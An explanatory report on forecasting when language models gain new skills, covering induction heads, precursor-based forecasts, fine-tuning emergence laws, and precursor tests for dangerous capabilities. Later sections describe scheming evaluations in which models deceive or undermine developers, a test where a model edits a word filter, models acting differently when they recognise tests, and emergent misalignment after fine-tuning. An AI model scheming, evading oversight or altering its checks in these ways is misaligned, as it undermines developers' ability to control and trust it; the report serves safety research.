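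Olsson and colleagues measured the effect of induction heads by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means that earlier text improves the model's predictions more. In their models, the score fell sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, at the same time as induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

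"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether the circuit caused the improvement by changing the architecture so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it, which meant the model no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. Lack of access to the previous token was therefore part of what had been holding the skill back. Few other studies of prerequisites have changed the component itself and observed a change in when the skill appears.

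Ge and colleagues found the same order in the larger Pythia model. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The second range is roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens, far later than the change that Olsson and colleagues saw. The two studies used different models and measurements, and a head can begin copying repeated text long before the model has formed all the features associated with it. A developer would need to fix the definition in advance, because the lead time could vary widely depending on which definition is used.

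A sharp change in behaviour can have gradual causes. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, many heads slowly became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement. Adding up small changes across heads might therefore give an earlier signal than waiting for one head to specialise. Some induction heads later produce function vectors instead, and heads of this kind contribute most to learning from examples in the finished model. A measure that tracked only induction would therefore show a decline while the broader ability was still improving.

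Induction heads appear in many models, and researchers have tried to forecast when they will form. But copying a repeated name, as these heads do, is far simpler than writing an exploit, and nobody has mapped the mechanism behind exploit writing in comparable detail.

### The local learning coefficient

One measure doesn't require a diagram. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many different parameter settings do the same thing. It describes how freely a model's parameters can move before the loss gets noticeably worse. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the current one, then for small ε

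V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC.

In a model with one parameter, w, whose best value is 0, a loss of w² stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is much flatter near zero, the LLC is 1/4. Making the tolerance ε 100 times stricter shrinks the first region to a tenth of its size, but the second only to about a third. A higher LLC means the parameters have to be set more precisely, which roughly corresponds to a more complex solution.

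For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameter settings close to a checkpoint. Barez and colleagues describe work by Hoogland and colleagues in which the LLC curve changed direction at about the same times as transformers formed recognisable structures. In another study, researchers estimated the LLC separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. The curves differed between heads with different jobs, which led the researchers to a previously undocumented circuit for common groups of tokens.

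A developer could calculate the LLC without knowing what skill to expect, but a change in it wouldn't identify the skill. Calculating it separately for each attention head also takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated this only on toy models. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### Measures designed in hindsight

Most of these results depend on already knowing how the finished mechanism works. Nanda and colleagues could measure progress towards the clock algorithm because they had first found it in a trained network. A developer worried about a skill that no model has yet could not build such a measure, because there would be no finished mechanism to examine.

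Researchers who search for precursors after a skill has appeared can also easily find one by accident. A model has many heads, features and probe directions, and they change throughout training. Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 of them, and each has a 5% chance of shifting shortly before a given skill appears. About 50 will look like early signs even if none is related to the skill. Interventions such as suppressing the attention pattern or supplying the previous token help rule out coincidence, but they don't give a false-alarm rate.

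Researchers could run a fairer test for a skill that some models already have. They could design a measure on one completed run, fix the level that counts as a warning, and apply the measure to new runs before testing the skill. *PolyPythias* gives some reason to expect this to work, since internal representations developed at similar times in most of its repeated runs. The measure might still fail on a larger model that does the same task differently. Barez and colleagues note that even within one run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same.

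Interpretability teams at two leading developers have also moved away from trying to understand models completely. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining a model's mechanisms in terms of parts that people can understand. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including work on catching misaligned behaviour during training. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor from their outputs alone. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

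Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that much of the apparent tangle in earlier networks came from fixable problems. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, developers could find the mechanisms behind existing skills much faster and build progress measures from them. They would still have to show that those measures rise before the skill does in a run whose outcome they don't yet know.

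## Forecasts made before a skill appears

A signal inside a model can support three kinds of claim. A detection claim is that the signal shows a skill at about the time the skill arrives. A precursor claim is that the signal changed before the skill appeared in a run that has already finished. A forecast is a prediction, made in advance, of whether or when the skill will arrive, so it can turn out to be wrong. Developers need forecasts, but most research on internal signals supports only detection or precursor claims.

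*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect misalignment during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. The monitor measures a checkpoint's activations along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and estimates how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. Across 468 checkpoints, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged the problem no later than the behavioural tests did. The monitor could save a developer a lot of testing, but it only estimates a checkpoint's current state and doesn't predict what the model will do after more training.

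### Scoring a warning

A forecast's lead time is the amount of training between the warning and the skill's appearance. It means little without a false-alarm rate, and that rate must be the share of runs that never acquire the skill but still trigger a warning, not the share of checkpoints. The 2.0% error rate in the misalignment study is per checkpoint, and each run had 13 checkpoints. If errors were independent, a safe run would have a 23% chance of at least one false warning.

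Interval coverage is the share of forecast ranges, such as "between steps 5,800 and 6,200", that contain the step at which the skill actually appears. Ranges given with 90% confidence should contain the actual step about 90% of the time. Very wide ranges reach that level easily, so the width matters too.

A useless method can score well on any one of these figures. A rule that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A rule that raises the alarm 50 steps before the skill appears can rank the runs perfectly from earliest to latest, but it leaves no time to act.

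The right balance between missed warnings and false alarms depends on the consequences of each. Barez and colleagues describe work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, such as someone's personal details. A missed warning there means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute, so the researchers gave priority to catching every case. When the forecast is about a dangerous skill in a large run, both errors have serious consequences.

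Forecasts also have to work for individual runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested five sizes of Pythia model, with ten random seeds for each. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, models of the same size succeeded at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but a developer couldn't have predicted the next run from the average for its size.

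### Thirty runs that differed only in their seed

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a known precursor could forecast induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, in each run. The precursor was the previous-token head that induction relies on.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language in which each token set the odds for the next one. Some sequences repeated at varying distances, so the models could lower their loss by learning to copy. The runs differed only in their random seed. Howe counted the skill as present when a model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A nat is a unit of loss, and an advantage of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The warning that the skill was about to appear was triggered when a head in the first layer reached a score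 of 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

Across runs, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier warnings also acquired the skill earlier (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

Howe compared this with a warning based on the training loss, choosing the loss threshold after seeing the results so that the warning would perform as well as possible. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. By then the loss was already falling because the model was learning to copy. Howe had originally planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally useful.

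Two other predictors did worse. Aoyama and Wilcox had published a formula that uses the training settings and the statistics of the data to predict when induction will appear. Since the settings were the same in all 30 runs, the formula predicts the same time for every run. The timing of the models' first slight improvements at copying didn't help either. Its correlation with when the skill arrived was −0.03.

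To turn the warning into a range, Howe used half of the 30 runs to measure how far the forecasts typically missed. Howe then forecast that the skill would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning in a new run, which was correct for all 15 remaining runs. With so few runs, the true share that would fall within the range could still be as low as about 82%. The range was still informative because it was only 300 steps wide, while the arrivals in all 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps.

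### Runs in which the skill could not form

Few models fail to gain the skill in ordinary training, so Howe made 15 runs where the model could not learn it. Ten used the same language without repetition, so the models had nothing to copy. The other five used models with only one layer, which is too few for the induction circuit. None of the 15 runs triggered the warning.

Howe then fixed the rule in writing and applied it to new runs with different settings.

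| Test | What changed | Arrivals inside the predicted range | Rank correlation | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0.977 (all 30 runs) | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A new invented language | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

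These are real forecasts because the rule existed before the runs. Howe recorded each rule and prediction in a public code repository, but no outside body held the records.

However, the control runs were an easier test than they look. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061 in those runs. Apart from repeats, the next token in this language can be predicted from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token doesn't help a model that can't copy.

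Howe next built a language in which the previous token also affected the odds, so that a model would benefit from looking back whether or not it could copy. In all ten runs where Howe had blocked induction, a previous-token head formed anyway, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the warning was a false alarm each time. Ordinary text resembles this second language more than the first. For example, what follows "York" depends partly on whether the word before it was "New". A previous-token head is therefore likely to form in a real language model whether or not induction will follow, so its appearance alone is weak evidence that induction is coming.

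Howe fixed this by requiring both the previous-token head and the first slight signs of copying to appear at the same evaluation. Howe had specified this combination before running the test. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, since early copying also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

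It isn't clear why the combination predicted so well when the skill would appear. In the second language, the head forms early for unrelated reasons, so the timing of the combined warning probably depends on when copying begins. But in the first language, early copying hadn't helped predict the timing. A developer couldn't assume that the same half of the signal would be the useful one in a new setting.

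The properly combined signal gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all its tests. If the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would still be no false alarms in 33 runs about 5% of the time, so the data can't rule out a rate of up to roughly 9%. At that rate, a developer watching for 20 skills that never arrive would see about two false alarms per run. For the harder language alone, there were no false alarms in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

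### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The first two blind tests didn't change how fast the models learned, but later tests did. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the gap between warning and skill grew to 2.27 times its former length. When Howe halved the batch size, the amount of data in each step, the gap grew to 2.35 times. A rule that always predicts the skill about 975 steps after the warning would have failed in both cases.

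The ratio between the two times was much more stable. In 80 runs across both languages and all the settings, the warning came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the skill's arrival, and always between 73.9% and 89.8%. Howe turned this into a new rule:

arrival is between 1.11 × t and 1.36 × t,

where t is the step at which the warning goes off. A warning at step 10,000 predicts arrival between steps 11,100 and 13,600, with a central estimate of about 11,900.

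Howe found the ratio by looking back at finished runs, so it needed to be tested on new ones. In a third blind test, at a learning rate not used in any earlier run, all five arrivals fell inside the predicted range. The new blocked runs again produced no false alarms.

The ratio rule works across more settings than the fixed delay, but it is much less precise. Under the original settings, a typical warning came at around step 5,500. From that, the ratio rule would predict that the skill will appear between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a 1,375-step range. Someone who had seen the earlier runs could do nearly as well by ignoring the warning and always guessing 5,650 to 7,400. The ratio rule is more useful when a developer has changed the settings and doesn't know when to expect the skill.

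Nobody knows why the ratio is about 84%, or whether it applies to other skills. If it did, and a skill appeared on day 20 of a training run, the developer would get about three days' notice.

### What failed, and how far the results reach

Howe developed the scoring rules on 466 earlier runs of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. Several promising methods failed on those runs.

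One forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. It relied partly on the overall size of the network's parameters, which normally changes in a regular way during the delay. When Howe's experiments interfered with that size, the forecaster stopped giving useful notice. The experiments had disturbed the same measurements that prevented false alarms. A simpler probe still worked, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked as if they were about to succeed.

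Another probe seemed to predict a skill 34,200 steps in advance. But it produced false alarms in a confirmation test, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the experimental changes to training. On a set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep false alarms below 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did just before they generalised. Researchers discovered these problems only because they had included runs that failed.

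Public checkpoints give some evidence that the previous-token head is a precursor to copying outside invented languages too. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, and the head formed first in all three families. The OLMo 2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but no copying ability. The next checkpoint Howe reports, at 21 billion tokens, had both.

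These models' checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the signal forecasts differences between runs. All five Pythia series gained the skill at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, and Howe took this as a sign that the settings determine the timing. But the previous checkpoint is at 1.07 billion tokens. In Howe's own 30 runs, the last to gain the skill took only 1.31 times as long as the first, so differences of that size between the Pythia runs could easily have fallen between two checkpoints.

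The positive results cover one skill, in two-layer models trained on invented languages, with a precursor that other researchers had already identified. For most worrying skills, nobody knows of a precursor. Howe could also estimate the delay from dozens of runs, all done on a single consumer graphics card, whereas a leading developer usually trains its largest model once. Howe suggests building a library of smaller runs in which removing the relevant training signal or changing the architecture prevents the skill from forming.

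### Making the skill appear early by fine-tuning

The main alternative uses fine-tuning and doesn't require knowledge of a mechanism. Fine-tuning on a task can bring out a skill in models too weak to show it when prompted, and with more fine-tuning examples, the skill appears in even weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measure this shift to estimate how strong a model would have to be to show the skill without any fine-tuning.

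They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, L, where lower is stronger, and describe its score on the task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the skill appears, and A is how quickly the score rises after that. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that they fit to the results. This second equation is the emergence law. To forecast the score of a prompted model, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

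Suppose k is 0.01, α is 2 and C is 1.80. The law then predicts that the skill will appear at a loss of 2.28 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.01 with 100, and 1.83 with a five-example prompt. A developer whose model has reached a loss of 2.0 would see the skill after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and could forecast that the model will show it with the five-example prompt once the loss falls another 0.17 nats.

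Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law on six to nine checkpoints of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model, which scored close to chance on all four when prompted. They then compared the forecasts with the performance of checkpoints from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which did learn the tasks.

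| Task | Forecast loss | Actual loss | 90% range for the forecast | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |

The single forecasts and the ranges come from separate calculations, which is why the GSM8K forecast falls just outside its own range.

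All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, the limit that Snell and colleagues set for success. That limit is fairly loose. The losses of the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family differ by only about 0.075 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to more than a doubling in model size.

The ranges did worse than the single forecasts. Each was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the actual loss, but only two of the four did. On MMLU, the skill appeared later than the range predicted. On CoLA, it appeared earlier, which is the more dangerous error because a developer would not yet have expected the skill. Four tasks are too few to measure coverage well, but these results give no reason to trust the stated confidence.

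The last column of the table shows how far ahead the method could forecast when Snell and colleagues withheld the most advanced 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. A factor of 4.3 means that the first model to show the skill needed 4.3 times as much training compute as the strongest model used for the forecast. Beyond these limits, the forecasts often failed badly. When the researchers withheld four checkpoints on MMLU, the error reached 2.3 nats, larger than the predicted loss itself.

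The method can also fail without warning. On CommonsenseQA, withholding only the last checkpoint produced an error of almost 1 nat, and every value in the 90% range was off by at least 0.86. On GSM8K, the error was just over the allowed limit with three checkpoints withheld but within it with four, so noise probably affects how far ahead the method seems able to forecast.

Fitting the law also took Snell and colleagues between 78 and 189 fine-tuning runs per task, because they fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full data and on two random samples of each smaller amount. Good forecasts were sometimes possible with only three well-spaced checkpoints. Training only a small set of added parameters shifted when the skill appeared about as much as full fine-tuning did, and it uses fewer computing resources per run. Giving the model more examples in its prompt had almost no effect on when the skill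 appeared.

### Testing the emergence law on harder skills

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they could not check, because they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than the three they tested. When prompted, all three solved fewer than 0.2% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They forecast that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion.

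*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the approach to SWE-bench, where models must fix faults in real software projects. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B raised success rates from about 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted laws had typical errors of 2.22 and 1.02. The law can therefore describe how performance on a realistic task changes with fine-tuning data. But a close fit to the two fine-tuned models is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model.

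Snell and colleagues suspect fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change pretraining would eventually have made or brings out a skill the model already has. A developer would want to know which, because if the model already has the skill, anyone who can fine-tune it can bring that skill out.

### Giving weak models part of the answer

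Scaling laws for ordinary scores are a poor way to forecast new skills. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks (2025)* re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. When every small model scores close to zero, there is no trend to extend to larger models.

One way to create a trend is to make the test easier by a measured amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a model part of a worked solution and vary how much they include. They then fit one curve that predicts accuracy from hint size and training compute, and use it to predict how accurate a large model will be with no hint.

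The method works if the hint a model needs shrinks at a steady rate as training compute grows. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ operations gets half the problems right when it sees 60% of each solution, and a model trained with 10²¹ needs to see only 40%. If each further tenfold increase in compute lowers that share by another 20 percentage points, a model trained with 10²³ operations should get half the problems right with no hint.

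The most detailed test used a family of models called Delphi and a different kind of hint. A stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the weaker model chose. A scaling law that used these hints, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted GSM8K accuracy at 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points for scaling laws that used hints and 21 for ordinary ones.

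The Delphi forecast reached 1,000 times ahead in compute, compared with a fourfold limit for the emergence law, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. Delphi's accuracy depended on repeated runs. The average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most compute levels, but 10.2 points with only the original seeds.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to predict which models will make the best coding agents after post-training. Pretrained models usually fail at coding-agent tasks because they can't operate the tools, so Yu and colleagues took successful attempts by stronger models and found the step at which the software first passed its tests. They gave each pretrained model everything before that step and asked it to write the step.

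Across ten pretrained models, the share of tasks finished within 16 tries had a rank correlation of 0.988 with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The correlation for HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, was −0.394. A model that can't complete any task alone may therefore already differ measurably from one with less potential. But the result is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how good an agent any of the models will become or when in training the ability will appear.

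### What each method needs and predicts

| Method | What a developer needs | What it predicts | How far ahead in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal precursor (Howe) | A known precursor, plus many small runs with and without the skill | When the skill will arrive in a particular run | About 1.2 times the training so far |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples for the task and several checkpoints | The loss at which the skill will appear | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
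| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions and a family of smaller models | The accuracy of a larger model | Up to 1,000 times the compute in the most detailed test |
| Completing successful attempts (Yu and colleagues) | Successes by a stronger model and an automatic test | Which models will do best after post-training | From pretraining to the post-trained model |

The precursor is the only one of these signals that has passed tests on runs started after the researcher fixed the rule. But it gives the shortest notice and requires the most knowledge about how the skill works. The other three methods start from the task, so a developer can use them without understanding the mechanism, though they need training examples, solutions or successful attempts. Producing these can be hazardous if the skill is dangerous, and may be impossible if no person or model has the skill yet.

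The studies of fine-tuning and hints also provide little evidence about false alarms. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks that larger models were known to have learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any combination of benchmark and model family in which every model scored zero, because they considered predicting zero trivial. Those are the cases in which a method could wrongly forecast a skill, so developers need to see how it performs on them before delaying a training run because of its warning.

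## Precursor tests for dangerous capabilities

Testers break a dangerous capability, such as deceiving a developer, into simpler skills and treat a model's success on those skills as a warning. They rely on these behavioural precursors because nobody knows of an internal precursor, like the one Howe used, for such a capability.

### Breaking a capability into parts

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call each of these simpler skills a precursory capability. They define it as a "but for" skill, meaning that the larger action is impossible without it. The idea comes from event trees, which engineers use to analyse accidents at nuclear power plants. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to pick the lock, which takes precision, knowledge of how locks work and, more basically, the ability to hold the tools.

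They sort precursors into zones by how close each is to the final capability. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The table shows a simplified version.

| Distance from scheming | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Furthest | Reason about itself, and about how others can affect it |
| | Reason that others have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs |
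| | Reason that it is less likely to achieve its goals if others discover them |
| | Achieve goals covertly, and lie about its goals or abilities |
| | Do the same under strong oversight |
| Closest | Manipulate tests without anyone noticing |

The two ends of this scale give the least useful warnings. Many harmless models can reason about themselves, so success there doesn't suggest that scheming is near. A model that can hide its goals under strong oversight can already scheme, so that test comes too late. The capabilities in the middle are more informative but harder to test, because they concern what a model can work out about its own situation.

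Pistillo and Stix want developers who find precursors to tell government AI safety institutes immediately, before the model is released. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list of precursors, which would replace the different thresholds developers set for themselves.

If a dangerous capability requires a skill, a model that lacks the skill can't have the capability. Having the required skills isn't always enough, though, since the models in Qu's experiments mastered two operations but never combined them. A failed precursor test is therefore the most reassuring result, but also the hardest to trust. The model may have the skill and not show it, or the skill may be necessary only for the route to the capability that the tester had in mind.

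### When the warning comes late or not at all

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how a precursor test can fail to give warning when the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the gap between tests. Suppose a developer tests a model after 1, 4 and 16 units of training compute. If the precursor appears at 5 units and the dangerous capability at 15, the developer finds both at once in the test at 16.

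More frequent testing would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the precursor and the dangerous capability appeared at the same time. This could happen if both depended on the same improvement, such as the ability to keep track of a long plan. Better elicitation can have the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

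They also point out that a model can learn a missing skill from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component test might succeed at the whole task after reading a few examples or a manual. They conclude that precursor tests can't reliably forecast what future models will do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ways the tests could fail, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

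### Testing precursors against scheming itself

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports one such experiment. Apollo, where Pistillo and Stix developed their taxonomy, designed tests of two skills it considered necessary for scheming in May 2024 and published tests of scheming itself in December 2024. It later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, to see whether results on the first set would have predicted results on the second.

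One set of precursor tests covered self-reasoning. In one test, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter blocked the word, so the model had to notice and change the filter. The other set covered theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one of these tests, a model ordered supplies for a party that would reveal a baby's sex, and had to keep the user from learning the sex beforehand. In the scheming tests, a model received a goal, discovered that its developers or users wanted something else, and could deceive or undermine them to achieve its goal.

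Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how much help the prompt gave. In the easy version of the email test, the prompt explained the filter and named the file that listed the blocked words. The medium version suggested trying the word first and looking for clues, and the hard version gave no hint.

The difficulty levels mostly worked as intended. When Apollo Research compared the easy and medium versions, models scored higher on the easy version in 75.9% of cases for the precursor tests and 55.3% for the scheming tests, and lower in about 8% of cases for each. Scores on the medium and hard versions were often tied because many models scored zero on both.

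The precursor scores then failed most of the checks that an early warning should pass. Apollo Research looked for rules of the form "no model scores above 10% on scheming until it averages 30% on the precursors", trying 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high, such as 85%, that the rule was almost trivially true. If the precursors come first, their scores should also be higher than the scheming scores, which was mostly true for the easy and medium versions but not for the hard ones. A straight-line fit from precursor scores to scheming scores explained little of the variation. The easy versions predicted scheming best, and the hard ones were useless or misleading.

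Apollo Research gives two explanations. First, the hard precursor tests usually depend on one unexpected insight, such as realising that something is altering the model's own output. Even very capable models rarely check for this, so they score zero despite otherwise reasoning well. Second, the scheming tests measure both whether a model can scheme and whether it tends to. If a model can scheme but doesn't, the precursor tests will seem to have given a false alarm.

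The correlations with general capability fit the second explanation. Precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a published index of general capability, while scheming scores correlated at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. The index therefore accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores (the squares of the correlations). A developer would therefore have learned little from the precursor tests that an ordinary benchmark average didn't already show.

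This small, informal analysis of finished models shows that models with higher precursor scores didn't reliably scheme more. It doesn't show which skill came first within a training run. Apollo Research recommends testing directly for the dangerous capability wherever possible and checking old precursor tests against later results. However, direct testing gives no advance warning of a capability while every model still scores zero on it.

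### A tendency that fell between checkpoints

During training, a model's capabilities (what it can do) can change separately from its tendencies (what it does without being pushed). Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with an earlier checkpoint on seven scheming tasks. In one setting, the prompt tells the model to achieve its goal at all costs. In the other, the prompt gives no such push, and in one task it gives no goal at all.

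Without the push, the released model schemed about half as often as the earlier checkpoint. With the push, the overall rate didn't differ significantly between the two, and the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three. Further training had apparently reduced the model's tendency to scheme without removing its ability to.

Even the tests with a strong push don't measure ability alone. Apollo Research notes that any scheming proves a model is capable of it, but a model that schemes 70% of the time isn't necessarily better at it than one that schemes 30% of the time. The second model may be more reluctant. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. They mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of the cases that Apollo Research checked, but a model could notice a test without writing that down.

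For early warning, a developer needs to measure a model's capability and its tendency separately. To measure the capability, testers should try to make the model succeed, using strong instructions or fine-tuning. To measure the tendency, they should test it without this help and repeat the test at every stage of training, because a good or bad result at one checkpoint may not last. A forecast of scheming could also be right about the middle of a training run but wrong about its end, and someone who checked it against only the released model would count it as a false alarm.

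Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy the early checkpoint internally or externally. Apollo remains unsure whether that advice was too cautious, partly because it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic would use.

### Models trained without the hazardous text

Howe measured false alarms using models that could not learn the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made similar models on a much larger scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and removed text related to biological threats from some of the training data.

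The stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter sent those documents to a small classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtered models had the same architecture as the unfiltered one and trained on as many tokens, so the main difference between them was the content of their training data.

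To measure hazardous knowledge safely, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology that isn't itself dangerous. But many of the questions could be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, and three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. One dropped those 405 questions. The other dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options, and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability when shown only the question.

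| Filter in pretraining / midtraining | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong / strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong / weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Weak / weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Weak / strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models scored no better than chance when the options were hidden, while their general knowledge barely changed. The gaps between unfiltered and filtered models were 6 to 12 points, well beyond the sampling error of about 2 points. To check whether the filter had merely deprived the models of practice at multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

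Pairs like these could serve as controls for an early warning. A researcher could develop a warning rule on the unfiltered run and then, without changing it, check that it doesn't trigger on the filtered ones. Most of the released models come with intermediate checkpoints, so this wouldn't require new pretraining. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. This makes them better controls than models trained only to suppress knowledge, which brief fine-tuning can often restore.

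O'Brien and colleagues used the models to study safeguards, and they are imperfect for testing warnings. The unfiltered model reached only 36% with the answer options hidden, so there may be no clear point at which the capability appears for a warning to forecast. The test measures factual knowledge of biology, which is far less than the ability to carry out an attack. The filter also removed some ordinary biology, so a warning might not trigger on the filtered models simply because they lack general background, even if it detects nothing specific to the hazard.

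There are also too few runs. The released collection includes one unfiltered pretraining run and three filtered ones, and the lightest filter removed less than 1% of the documents. Even if a warning did not trigger in any of the three filtered runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63%. O'Brien and colleagues put the contract for all their pretraining at $476,000, so repeating each run with several random seeds would be expensive for most researchers, though not for a leading developer.

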